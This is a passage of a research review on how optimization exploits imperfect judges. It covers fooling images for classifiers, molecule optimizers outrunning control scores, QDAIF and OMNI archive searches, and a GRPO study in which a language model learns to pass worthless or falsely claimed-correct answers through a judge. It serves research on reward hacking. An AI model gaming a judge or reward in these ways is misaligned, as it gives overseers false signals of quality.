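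Lehman and colleagues extended the method to 3D objects and asked people about the results. They rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the classifier's six confidence scores together, so a pattern that fooled it from only one side would score badly. Confidence rose throughout the search, but some of the gain had little to do with shape. Letting the background color evolve raised scores significantly. The researchers let it evolve because a classifier trained on photographs may recognize a fish only against blue water.

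In the test with people, 23 volunteers answered 20 questions. For each, they ranked three images by how much they resembled a named class. The classifier had given one image a confidence above 0.95 for that class and another about 0.2, and had confidently assigned the third to a different class. The volunteers ranked both the high- and moderate-confidence images significantly above the one assigned to a different class, which was never the overall favorite.

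The evolved objects therefore somewhat resembled their classes. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people couldn't recognize the images, because picking the best match for a given name is much easier than naming an object unprompted. The questions also came only from cells where the search had reached high confidence.

The comparison between images at 0.95 confidence and those at 0.2 matters more for overoptimization. The volunteers' rankings generally followed the classifier's order, but Lehman and colleagues report statistical significance only for comparisons with the image from a different class. Even if volunteers had clearly preferred the high-confidence images, the resemblance could have peaked somewhere between the two confidence levels.

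### Control scores for molecules

In drug design, a classifier often replaces a slow laboratory test. It predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, and a program then searches for molecules with high predicted activity. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to test, without making any of the molecules, whether the search exploits the classifier.

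They split the known molecules for a protein in half and trained three random forests to predict whether a molecule is active. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active.

| Score | Training data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization score | First half | Guides the search |
| Model control score | First half, with a different random seed | Reveals errors specific to one forest |
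| Data control score | Second half | Reveals errors specific to one set of data |

The researchers then ran three optimizers ten times each on three proteins. A genetic algorithm mutated and crossed molecules and kept the best. A neural sequence model generated molecules as strings of characters, and the program repeatedly fine-tuned it on its highest-scoring outputs. A particle swarm moved points representing molecules through a continuous space, using the high-scoring locations found by some points to guide the others.

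*An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a detailed summary of the paper, reports that the optimization score rose faster than the control scores for all three optimizers and all three proteins. The data control score lagged furthest, and sometimes stalled or fell while the optimization score was still rising. Many of the winning molecules contained unstable or almost impossible structures, such as long chains of atoms other than carbon.

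The genetic algorithm and the swarm don't change the weights of any neural network they use, so the gap can't be a side effect of fine-tuning the generator. But we can't tell from the trajectories which optimizer exploits a classifier fastest, because one generation of a genetic algorithm and one round of fine-tuning are different amounts of work. To rank the methods from these trajectories, we would have to plot the control scores against the optimization score reached, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

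Renz and colleagues recommend ending the search when the control scores stop rising. This requires setting aside data to train a control classifier, which leaves less for the classifier that guides the search.

### The baseline a widening gap needs

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, showed that the same gap in scores could appear without any quirks for the search to exploit. The control scores therefore need not mean that the search first finds molecules that really are active and later exploits the classifier's quirks, though that is a natural reading. The researchers held out a tenth of each data set, added close chemical relatives to get smoother estimates, and applied the classifiers to these molecules, none of which came from a search.

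The classifiers already disagreed, and the difference between the optimization score and the data control score grew with the optimization score, reaching about 0.3 for the top-scoring molecules. For the protein EGFR, even the molecules with the highest optimization scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. The data sets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, with as few as 40 active ones, so two forests trained on different halves could be about equally accurate and still give high scores to different molecules.

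A widening gap therefore has to be compared with the gap that selection alone would produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that untouched molecules with an optimization score of 0.3 have an average control score of 0.10, and those with an optimization score of 0.5 have an average control score of 0.18. A search that moves from the first group to the second widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.32, but its molecules are no more overrated than ordinary ones with the same optimization score. If the control score at the end were 0.05 instead of 0.18, the search would have found molecules that the classifier overrates more than usual.

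Langevin and colleagues made this comparison throughout the search. At each step, they drew control scores from untouched molecules with optimization scores similar to those of the generated molecules, and computed the range that should contain 95% of control scores. The generated molecules' actual control scores never fell below this range. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, regressional effects could account for the whole gap.

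The gap is score inflation whichever explanation is right, but when to stop searching depends on the cause, because ordinary noise alone doesn't make further search harmful.

Langevin and colleagues say they haven't ruled out exploitation. Their test uses a range wide enough to hold 95% of individual molecules, which can hide a substantial shift in the average. It also needs untouched molecules with scores as high as the search reaches, but for EGFR there were none above about 0.6, where a strong search is most likely to end up.

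They also ran the three optimizers on two tasks for which they had built classifiers that agreed from the start, and the gap largely disappeared. But they had also changed the starting molecules from a random sample of a large chemical database to the held-out molecules, which resemble the classifiers' training data. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of better classifiers from the benefit of starting the search with molecules similar to that data.

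In both tasks, the sequence model still produced molecules that no chemist would want, some with the same ring repeated several times and others with long chains containing sulfur-sulfur bonds. The control scores did not reflect this because all three forests predict the same narrow property from the same kind of chemical description. Agreement between them can show that the search isn't exploiting one forest's peculiarities, but not that it is producing useful drugs.

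The baseline would be easy to adapt to a story archive. Readers and the judge would first rate a sample of stories that the generator wrote without selection. Researchers would then compare each elite with unselected stories that have the same judge score. If readers liked the elites less than the unselected stories, the search would have found stories that the judge overrates more than usual. If the gap between the judge's scores and readers' ratings were the same in both groups, it would point to ordinary noise. The sample would have to be large, or selected stories would soon outscore everything in it.

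### High scores and poor chemistry

The choice of generator affects how misleading a high score can be. In *GuacaMol*, Brown, Fiscato and colleagues (2018) compared several optimizers on 20 molecule-design tasks with a maximum total score of 20. They also ran the 100 best molecules from each task through filters chemists use to reject unsuitable compounds.

| Method | Total score | Share of top molecules passing the filters |
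|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm on molecular graphs | 17.98 | 40% |
| Neural sequence model | 17.34 | 77% |
| Best molecules already in the database | 12.14 | 77% |

The genetic algorithm had the highest score, but its molecules passed the filters only about half as often as the sequence model's. Most of the scoring formulas combined simple measures, such as similarity to a known drug, and contained no learned classifier. The low pass rate therefore came from the formulas' omission of stability and ease of manufacture, which nothing in the search made up for, rather than from a learned judge's errors about chemistry. An interestingness judge can fail in the same way if its prompt leaves out something that readers take for granted.

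More than half of the genetic algorithm's lead came from one task, where it scored 0.89 and the sequence model scored 0.55. The task was to find molecules as different as possible from the drug sitagliptin that still had its formula and some of its properties. The sequence model's tendencies, which helped keep its molecules chemically sensible, may have lowered its score when the goal was to be different. If so, open-ended search constantly faces the same trade-off between sensible and different outputs.

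Brown and colleagues attribute the better quality of the sequence model's molecules to its pretraining on a large collection of real molecules. The genetic algorithm had no such pretraining. Because the two systems differed in both their optimization method and their source of new candidates, the comparison doesn't show that evolution produces worse molecules than gradient training.

Brossard, Frigo and Dehaene (2021), in *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold*, compare selection using a good pretrained generator with reinforcement learning. Their program removes a few atoms from a molecule and has the pretrained network regrow the missing part. It always keeps the new version if the score is higher, and sometimes keeps it if the score is lower. The score never changes the network's weights. They report that this method produced realistic molecules, while reinforcement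 learning often produced unrealistic ones, even when it included measures to keep molecules realistic.

The method also has a counterpart to the KL penalty. If the network had learned the distribution of real molecules perfectly, the program would in the long run visit each molecule with a probability proportional to

P(x) · exp(score(x)/T),

where P(x) is the network's probability of producing the molecule and T is a setting that controls how readily the program accepts a lower score. This is the same form of distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for. MAP-Elites has no such pull back towards ordinary artifacts, because it never accepts a lower score within a cell. An archive search could borrow the idea by occasionally letting a more typical story replace a slightly higher-scoring one.

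A program can satisfy novelty measures just as easily without doing good work. Renz and colleagues wrote a program, AddCarbon, that takes a known molecule and inserts one carbon atom. It scored at least 0.999 out of 1 on GuacaMol's tests of validity, uniqueness and novelty. The novelty test detects only exact copies, so a molecule with one added atom counts as new.

### From classifiers to language-model judges

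These classifiers differ from a modern interestingness judge in ways that mostly made them easier to exploit. An image classifier has to divide its confidence among its classes, even when the image is just noise and belongs to none of them. A language model can answer that a picture shows nothing or that a story makes no sense. The extra "fooling" class was a crude version of this option that worked much better on photographs than on digits.

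Classifiers also give a search more guidance than language-model judges do. A classifier's confidence changes a little with almost every change to the image, so evolution can raise it from 1% to 2% and beyond without making anything recognizable. A judge that scores stories from 1 to 10 gives the same score to many slightly different stories, which leaves the search no basis for choosing among them. Designers sometimes average repeated scores to get finer distinctions, which would also make the judge easier to exploit in small steps.

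The classifier experiments are better evidence about the search than about today's judges. They show that selection can exploit a frozen network without gradients or a generator that has its own intentions, even when the archive is divided into a thousand cells. They can't establish how many exploitable errors remain in a model trained on vastly more data, or how often a language model's revisions would trigger them.

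In the Picbreeder experiment by Earle and colleagues, vision-language models chose among images drawn by pattern networks much like those of 2014. The models picked parents according to their own preferences rather than maximizing a score, so the search pressure was probably much weaker. The researchers still found the human collection more evocative and more diverse. When they varied the models' prompts with up to 1,000 different personalities, the archive's measured visual diversity rose from 0.614 to 0.665 with no loss on their measure of quality, but nondescript, noisy and "potentially adversarial" images spread through it.

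The measures of diversity and quality came from other frozen networks, so they may have failed to detect the problem or even rewarded it. A network that compares images can rate noise as very different from everything else, much as a classifier once classified static as a lion.

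## Archive searches scored by language models and checked by people

The classifier experiments only approximate a search in which a language model judges quality. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* comes closer to a direct test. The researchers evolved short texts using a frozen language model as the judge, then had people rate the results. People's ratings rose with the judge's scores over most of the scale, but were unrelated to them among the highest-scoring texts.

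### From a yes-or-no question to a score

The researchers used their method, QDAIF, to evolve opinion pieces about eating vegetables and short stories about a spy and a politician. For each new text, the program prompts the judge to answer yes or no to whether it is a good or relevant example. It then computes a score from 0 to 1 by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, the text scores about 0.75.

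A second question sorts opinions by whether they are positive or negative. It sorts stories by genre (romance or horror) in some runs and by ending (happy or tragic) in others. The probabilities of the two answers place the text in one of 20 cells between the extremes.

To make a new text, the program put a few texts from the archive in a prompt as examples, and a generator with 13 billion parameters continued the pattern. Each run began with three handwritten examples and lasted 2,000 iterations, an average of only 100 per cell. The researchers ran each setup with five random seeds.

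"Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" compared QDAIF with simpler methods. One used the same three handwritten examples in every prompt, so new texts could not build on earlier successful ones. Another, quality-only search, ignored the archive's cells and took its examples from the 100 highest-scoring texts so far.

Six people then rated texts from 28 experiments on a scale from 1 to 5, considering flow, plot, repetition and relevance. Two people independently rated each of five texts per experiment, which gave 280 annotations. The raters were co-authors and colleagues but did not know which method had produced a text.

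The texts from the fixed prompt were also the ones the judge scored highest in their cells, so using the fixed prompt amounts to best-of-n sampling within each cell. Comparing it with QDAIF therefore mainly tests what generating new texts from earlier winners adds.

### What people thought of the winners

| Method | Opinions | Stories sorted by genre | Stories sorted by ending | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
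| Fixed prompt | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.133 |
| Same examples in shuffled order | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 3.500 |
| Archive search (QDAIF) | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.900 |
| Quality-only search | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.533 |

By the judge's scores, QDAIF was significantly better than every alternative at filling the archive with good texts, but the human ratings did not confirm its lead over the fixed prompt. The human quality-diversity score adds up the average ratings for each kind of text that the raters recognized in a set, with a maximum of 1. QDAIF scored 0.772 and the fixed prompt 0.767.

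The fixed prompt has a higher average rating only because of the opinion pieces, where it received a perfect 5; QDAIF scored higher on both sets of stories. The perfect score may also partly reflect the researchers' own writing, since the generator sometimes copied whole passages from the handwritten examples. So the table doesn't show that generating new texts from earlier winners made the texts worse.

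It is also not good evidence that separate cells slow exploitation. QDAIF's average rating was 0.37 points higher than that of quality-only search, as we would expect if they did, but each average covers only 15 texts. If ratings of individual texts had a standard deviation of one point, chance would often produce a difference that large. Shuffling the handwritten examples in a prompt changed the average by 0.63 points, although neither version of that prompt used feedback from the scores. Quality-only search also did better than QDAIF on opinions.

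The researchers report that late in the quality-only runs, texts tended to share phrases and writing styles as their scores rose, which is one sign of the narrowing that cells are meant to prevent.

### The top of the scale

The researchers grouped texts by the judge's score and found that human ratings generally rose with it, except between 0.995 and 1, where the two were unrelated. They suspect that some texts had features that led the judge to answer a confident "yes" even though the texts weren't good.

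The search can keep selecting within this narrow band because the score is so fine-grained. A score of 0.995 means odds of 199 to 1 in favor of "yes", and 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1. Two texts with these scores would probably tie on a scale from 1 to 10, but here MAP-Elites replaces the first with the second, even though the score no longer reflects quality.

If scores in the top band are unrelated to quality, replacing texts there should leave the average rating about the same, which would be score inflation without overoptimization. The researchers suggest that people may have preferred some texts with slightly lower scores, in which case further search could make the archive worse. Their data aren't enough to tell which is right. The top band also mixes texts from different methods, so a few bad runs could have weakened the relationship between score and quality even if quality didn't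 fall during any run.

Part of the problem may be the question put to the judge. The judge had to say whether a text was good or relevant, while the raters also considered repetition. One of QDAIF's opinion pieces kept repeating the phrase "I would rather eat scrambled eggs". The judge might have caught this if the prompt had asked about repetition. A search can exploit such an omission even if the judge correctly answers the question it was given.

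### Starting without handwritten examples

The clearest mismatch between the judge and the raters appeared when the researchers removed the handwritten examples and had the generator write the first texts from only an instruction. The average human rating fell from 3.900 to 2.233, and the human quality-diversity score fell from 0.772 to 0.383. The judge's quality-diversity score changed much less, and its confidence intervals with and without the examples overlapped.

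Many of the unseeded texts had obvious flaws. All five opinion pieces in one set contained phrases such as "Here is a random opinion piece", which closely resemble the wording of the generator's prompt. Some stories began with titles that didn't belong there. Once such a text enters the archive, it can become an example in later prompts, and the generator may copy its flaws.

It is less clear that search pressure caused the damage. Stray titles and web addresses were already common in the first iterations, and in several runs they became rarer later. The judge may simply have accepted flaws that the generator produced from the start. If so, the handwritten examples helped because a generator that imitates clean texts produces fewer flawed ones for the judge to accept.

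How the program made new texts also affected the ratings. When it replaced only one example in the prompt at a time, texts from unseeded runs had an average rating of 2.8. Their opinion pieces averaged 4.3, higher than those from the seeded runs, but their stories sorted by genre averaged 1.5. Each set had only five texts, so it is hard to know how much of this pattern would recur.

### Other judges and generators

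The researchers also tried a cruder judge, which scored each opinion piece by how close its embedding was to that of the sentence "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The search exploited this by producing texts very similar to that sentence. In each of four matched comparisons, the average rating was higher with the language model (1.7 to 4.3) than with the embedding score (1.3 to 2.3). The choice of judge therefore clearly matters, at least when the alternative is this easy to exploit.

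Average human ratings of the stories rose with the size of the generator, from 3.43 at 13 billion parameters to 3.60 at 30 billion and 4.03 at 70 billion. But the runs with the largest generator ended with the lowest quality-diversity score from the judge.

In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, sorted them and rated them from 1 to 10. Its ratings were consistent, varying by at most one point for the same poem. But the human study covered only opinions and stories, so it provides no evidence of whether the poems GPT-4 rated highest were good.

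### Where the interestingness judge acts in OMNI

In QDAIF, the judge's score determines which text is kept in each cell of the archive. OMNI and its successor use a judge to select what an agent should learn next, which puts a different kind of optimization pressure on the judge.

In OMNI's experiments with a fixed list of tasks, the program measures the agent's recent progress, and the judge then filters out boring tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained this way in the simplified Minecraft learned 82 tasks, compared with 55 when the program chose tasks by progress alone and 4 when it chose them at random. The filtering also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or rewordings of them, such as "gather wood" instead of "collect wood".

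The judge performed about as well as the researchers' handmade oracle, which shows that it reproduced their own division between interesting and boring tasks. The result doesn't show whether other people would have divided the tasks the same way.

In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed new ones. Agents learned 13 of them, compared with 2 when the program added random tasks and practiced those showing progress. But most of the random tasks were too hard, so this result mainly shows that GPT-4 suggested tasks the agents could learn, and provides little evidence about whether those tasks were interesting.

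Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the approach to tasks that a language model writes as computer code, each with its own simulated world and reward function. Here the judge's idea of interestingness enters twice:

1. A language model sees a sample of related tasks from the archive and proposes one that is new and interesting.
2. Another model writes the code for it.
3. A judge compares the finished task with its closest neighbors in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different.
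4. An agent trains on the task, and a success detector, which is also code written by a model, checks whether the agent has completed it.
5. The task enters the archive as a success or, after several failed attempts, as a failure.

The second check can catch repetition that the first model missed because it was given only part of the archive, but it seldom intervened. In one run described in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected only 1. Nearly all the proposals may have been interesting, or the generator and the judge may have shared a loose standard for what counts as interesting. Either way, a filter that rejects one task in 23 exerts very little search pressure, so we shouldn't expect the search to exploit it much.

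Fifty people in a user study evaluated success, not interestingness, and their verdicts matched the success detector's 72.7% of the time. Agents do not train on the detector, which Faldor and colleagues argue makes it less open to reward hacking than the reward function. However, the detector still decides which tasks the archive records as learned, and later proposals build on that record. If its errors are systematic, they can influence the search without any agent exploiting them.

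The main measure of progress counts tasks that the agent has learned and that a language model rates as interesting given the tasks already solved. This count rose throughout the runs, but it would have risen in the same way if the model had rated too many tasks as interesting, so the rise doesn't show that the ratings were sound.

### Asking people what is different

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, used human judgment to learn how to sort artifacts, while leaving quality to another measure. A person sees three artifacts and says whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. If the second is, training lowers the loss

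max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the positions of the artifacts on a learned map, D is the distance between two positions and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the less similar artifact is farther away by at least m. The search then divides the map into cells.

The method, QDHF, periodically takes new artifacts from the archive, collects judgments on them and updates the map. Ding and colleagues compared it with a version that learned the map from random artifacts before the search and then froze it. On a simulated robot arm, the final archive had a quality-diversity score of 56.4 with the updated map and 31.8 with the frozen one. This supports the worry that a measure learned from early artifacts becomes less suitable as the search continues.

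This support is limited, partly because the "human" judgments came from the arm's true position, which simulates a person who never makes mistakes. In a maze, updating the map helped the search find more good solutions overall but did not raise the final archive's quality-diversity score (22.5 versus 23.7 for the frozen map). Also, a poor map sorts artifacts badly, which is different from overrating them.

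For images, a preference model trained on human similarity judgments replaced people during the search. Updating the map with that model's answers can adapt the map to new images but can't correct the model's mistakes. A second frozen model, CLIP, scored how well each image matched the prompt.

In a blind study, 50 people compared sets of finished images. For simple prompts, 58.4% of responses favored QDHF's sets and 31.9% favored images chosen by best-of-n sampling with the same CLIP score. For prompts that combined two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, 52.8% judged QDHF's set more accurate and 40.6% chose the alternative. The archive therefore added variety without losing what people wanted. But because participants compared whole sets, a more varied set could win even if its individual images were no better.

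### Later searches

A judge can also be too unreliable from the start to guide a search, even if the search never exploits its errors. Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Evolve to Inspire*, tried QDAIF on images with two vision-language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-VL, as judges. The models put similar images in very different cells, and their quality ratings did not match what the researchers saw.

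Inch and colleagues switched to novelty search, measuring the difference between images by the distance between their embeddings. Their method produced much more varied images than QDAIF did. About one image in 100 drifted from the subject of the prompt, because the search had no quality score to keep images on it. They did not measure how attractive the images were, so their results show an advantage only in variety.

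The two 2026 searches described earlier don't provide a hidden gold score over time either. Readers' ratings guided the book search by Ishida and colleagues, and Earle and colleagues compared only the finished collections.

### How closely current models match people

A judge's agreement with people on ordinary artifacts at least shows how good a proxy the judge is before a search optimizes against it. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* found that yes-or-no questions about single images yielded almost no information, so the researchers also asked people and GPT-4o which of two images was more interesting. They used 2,500 pairs, with five human answers for each.

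In 36% of pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever image came second. If a search always showed the newcomer second, this bias alone could let it replace the elite in about a third of such comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal the bias but double the number of calls.

The researchers dropped the affected pairs. On the rest, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of people 66.2% of the time, or 73.8% where at least four of the five people agreed. When they repeated the question, at least four out of five of GPT-4o's answers matched for 95.5% of pairs, so its disagreements with people were mostly stable preferences. For example, it consistently chose a metal sculpture of an insect over a bird that all five people preferred, citing the intricate craftsmanship. A search guided by such a preference could accumulate intricate objects.

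The researchers told the model to answer as people with eight different combinations of gender, continent and age, and it made the same choices each time on all 116 pairs that remained after they removed those with order effects. A designer who wants the judge to represent varied readers therefore can't assume that telling it to answer as different people will work.

Newer and more capable models were not reliably closer to people in judging how interesting mathematics problems are. Mishra and colleagues found that models in the Mistral family, not the more capable reasoning models, agreed most with people on the problems' average interest. The small Mistral 7B also came closest to matching the spread of human ratings, while GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest from it.

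Combining models worked better. A pool of three Mistral models and o3 matched the human spread about as closely as the two halves of the human sample matched each other, including on problems the researchers had not used to choose the pool. Adding more models tended to worsen the match. The pool's result is encouraging for designers who care about varied tastes, although pooled models may still share mistakes.

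Mishra and colleagues also had language models write 90 competition problems. The researchers removed the invalid ones by hand, and 30 people rated the rest. The models could produce problems that people found engaging. But a search that uses a judge of interestingness would need a separate check on validity, because an impossible problem may seem more interesting than a valid one.

### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

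A stronger judge probably delays exploitation more often than it prevents it. The comparison with embeddings shows that a better judge can give people much better results from the same search. In the reward-model experiments, larger proxies and larger judges also allowed a higher peak, but the gold score could still fall afterwards.

In the earlier example of good and hollow stories, a judge that widened the gap between the two groups' average scores from 1 to 1.5 would delay the crossover from about 260 draws to about 270,000. For a search that stops at 2,000 iterations, delaying the crossover that long might work as well as preventing it.

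A long search that builds new stories from its highest-scoring ones could reach the same region with far fewer calls. Generators are also improving, and a better generator can write better stories as well as hollow ones that are more persuasive.

Search need not eventually exploit a judge's errors. The errors might be so small, or so rare among the texts a generator can write, that they never change which artifacts the archive keeps. QDAIF's judge dates from 2023, and a current model might well reject phrases copied from a prompt. But tests of how well a judge agrees with people on unselected problems or images can't show that its errors leave the archive unchanged.

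### The missing curve

None of the experiments with QDAIF, OMNI, OMNI-EPIC, QDHF or the image search by Inch and colleagues includes human quality ratings of samples from several points in the same run. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* comes closest, describing how texts changed over the iterations, but its human ratings cover only the final archives. Quality as judged by people may therefore have risen throughout a run, leveled off, or peaked and then fallen.

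Filling this gap would not have required more than the same 280 annotations. Two people per text could have rated five cells at seven stages of each of four runs. That would give 20 texts per stage, probably enough to detect a fall of one point on the five-point scale, but not a slight decline. Runs of 2,000 iterations might still be too short for human ratings to peak, in which case the ratings would show only that the search had not yet overoptimized the judge.

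## Selection and gradient training compared on speed of exploitation

None of the archive searches that people checked was paired with policy training against the same judge, so they can't show which method exploits a judge faster. The closest evidence comes from a study of how gradient training picks up a judge's flaws and from experiments that applied different optimizers to the same score. Comparing the two methods also requires a definition of "faster".

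### Faster by what measure

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, so different starting noise gives a different image. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025) searched for starting noise that produces high-scoring images. After 15 steps, the best images from their genetic algorithm averaged 1.61 on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, while those from a gradient method averaged 0.71.

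But the genetic algorithm scored 16 images at every step and the gradient method only one, so it scored 240 images in total against 15. Drawing random noise in batches of 16 gave a best score of 1.41, so most of the lead may have come from the extra images. The genetic algorithm took less computing time per step when both methods produced the same number of images, but Jajal and colleagues expect gradient methods to score higher given enough steps. Which optimizer is faster therefore depends on whether we measure speed in steps, images or computing time, and on how long we run them.

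KL distance also isn't enough to determine whether selection or gradient training overoptimizes faster. Best-of-n overoptimizes after far fewer nats than PPO, but the two look similar when plotted against the proxy score. An archive with a frozen generator has no obvious KL distance.

Any two methods can be compared by judge calls or by the proxy score reached. Counting judge calls shows how long a search can run before exploitation begins. Comparing methods at equal proxy scores shows how much quality each one gives up to reach that score. A method that reached a score of 9 in very few calls could look bad on the first measure but good on the second, if its artifacts at that score were better than another method's.

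### How gradient training finds a flaw

The most detailed evidence on gradient training comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found*, the study that linked a flaw's exposure to its exploitation. The researchers trained a small language model on judges' verdicts using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, including empty text and unsupported claims to be correct.

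The model almost never produced such answers by itself, so they first fine-tuned it on a mixture of its own correct answers and worthless ones, varying each kind's share between runs. Before training the model against the judge, they measured each kind's exposure, which is its frequency multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it.

The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the judge's highest error rate in only 6 of the 12 and was the model's most frequent pattern in only 2. In 5 of the 12, it ranked first on neither factor.

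Gradient training began to exploit a flaw only after many encounters with it. The researchers defined the onset of exploitation as the point where a pattern's share of successful but wrong test answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points. By then, the pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps to onset. In the main runs, no pattern spread if it started below about two rewarded responses per step, out of 256.

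All the exploitation happened on hard problems, for a reason that lies in how GRPO weighs rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of the 8 responses in a group, each accepted response gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The weight is 2.5 when the judge accepts one response in eight and 0.7 when it accepts five. At first, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so the same successful trick carried about 2.6 times as much weight on a hard problem as on an easy one.

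Exposure predicts only which flaw is exploited first. In four additional runs, the researchers paired a frequent pattern with a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. The frequent pattern was exploited first in all four, but in three of them the rarer one had replaced it by step 300. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the exploited pattern, exploitation of another pattern began only 10 and 20 steps later than the original exploitation had.

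The results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately made the flaws common. Three control runs without the worthless examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. So the experiment is good evidence about which of several available flaws a policy will exploit, but weak evidence about how soon a policy would find one on its own.

### The same flaw in an archive

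The study had no archive, so this is inference. An archive can keep an overrated artifact as a parent after a single success, but that artifact fills only one cell. Other artifacts with the same flaw have to win the remaining cells one at a time.

Here is an invented example of how these two differences might balance. Suppose one response in 64 is flawed but fools the judge. At 256 responses per step, GRPO would at first reward four such responses per step. If exploitation required 500 of these rewards and training collected them at twice the initial rate, exploitation would begin after about 60 steps, or 16,000 judge calls.

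Now suppose an archive search uses the same judge and generator. One in 64 offspring of sound elites has the flaw and fools the judge, but half the offspring of flawed elites do. Each offspring lands in a random cell, and a flawed one replaces a sound elite there one time in five. If the archive has C cells and a share f of them is flawed, each judge call raises that share on average by

(1/C) · (1/5) · (1 − f) · [(1 − f)/64 + f/2].

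The last bracket is the chance that a new artifact has the flaw, and the factor 1 − f is the chance that it lands in a cell that doesn't have the flaw yet.

| Cells in the archive | Judge calls until 5% of cells are flawed | Judge calls until half are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 350,000 |

By this arithmetic, the flaw would become established sooner in an archive of 1,000 cells than in the policy, but much later in an archive of 10,000 cells. Inheritance matters more as the flaw spreads. If the offspring of flawed elites were no more likely than other offspring to have the flaw, reaching 5% would take 16 calls per cell instead of 10, but reaching half would take about 220 instead of 35.

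The least certain number is the one-in-five chance of replacing a sound elite. It should be higher where good work is rare, just as GRPO reinforced a successful trick more strongly when most honest attempts failed. For example, a cell for frightening stories set at sea might be easy to capture if the generator rarely writes a decent one, while a cell that already holds an excellent story with a top score might be impossible to capture.

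The example also leaves out rare flaws. A flaw that turned up once in 100,000 responses would almost certainly never produce the hundreds of rewards that GRPO seems to need to learn it, but one high score could be enough for an archive search to exploit it. Long archive searches may therefore exploit flaws that gradient training would miss.

### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

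Evolution strategies might seem to offer a direct test of selection against gradient training, but they don't store artifacts. They train a model's weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 copies of a language model at each step, added random noise to every weight in each copy, and scored the copies' responses. They then moved the original weights θ towards the noise that had worked best:

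θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ,

where εₙ is the noise in copy n, Zₙ is that copy's reward relative to the others, N is the number of copies and α is the step size. No gradient of the reward or the model is necessary, but the result is still one trained model, as in reinforcement learning.

One experiment used GRPO and evolution strategies to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, so short nonsense could score as well as a correct answer. GRPO sometimes produced such nonsense when the KL penalty was absent or very weak. Evolution strategies never did, although they had no KL penalty and reached slightly higher average rewards than GRPO at those settings. They also stayed closer to the starting model for a given reward.

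Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that this is because evolution strategies optimize the average reward over many noisy copies of a model. A set of weights that exploits the reward may stop doing so after a small random change, so exploitation raises that average only a little. They also suspect that GRPO encounters more exploits because it samples each word at random. The experiment is limited evidence about language-model judges because it had only four runs per setting and its reward was a formula with an obvious loophole.

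A model can also stay close to its starting point on one set of prompts while getting worse at other tasks. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on arithmetic puzzles, using evolution strategies and GRPO separately, and kept testing it on an unrelated commonsense task. Under evolution strategies, accuracy on that task fell by about 10% from its best level and kept falling after the puzzle score had leveled off. Accuracy stayed stable under GRPO, which changed the weights about a thousandth as much.

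This damage isn't reward hacking, since the puzzles had exact answers and no judge, though a designer might not care which of the two made the model worse. The studies' results also differ on speed. Qiu and colleagues usually needed less than a fifth as many evaluations as reinforcement learning to reach the same puzzle accuracy, whereas Abdi and colleagues found GRPO slightly or clearly ahead in seven of eight pairings of model and task.

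If averaging over a neighborhood is what protects evolution strategies, MAP-Elites lacks that protection, because it keeps each artifact based on a single score. An archive could imitate the averaging by scoring each elite together with several slight rewordings. A story whose high score vanished when a few words changed would then lose its cell. This wouldn't help against a broad bias, such as one toward twist endings, because the rewordings would have the twist too.

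### Image generators on a shared score

Image generation offers better comparisons, because researchers have applied several kinds of optimizer to the same reward and checked the results with a different model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, optimized images of animals for an aesthetic score. They checked the results with ImageReward because it also measures whether an image matches its prompt.

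| Method | How it raises the aesthetic score | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | Reinforcement learning | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | Gradients of the reward | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAS | Search with frozen weights | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
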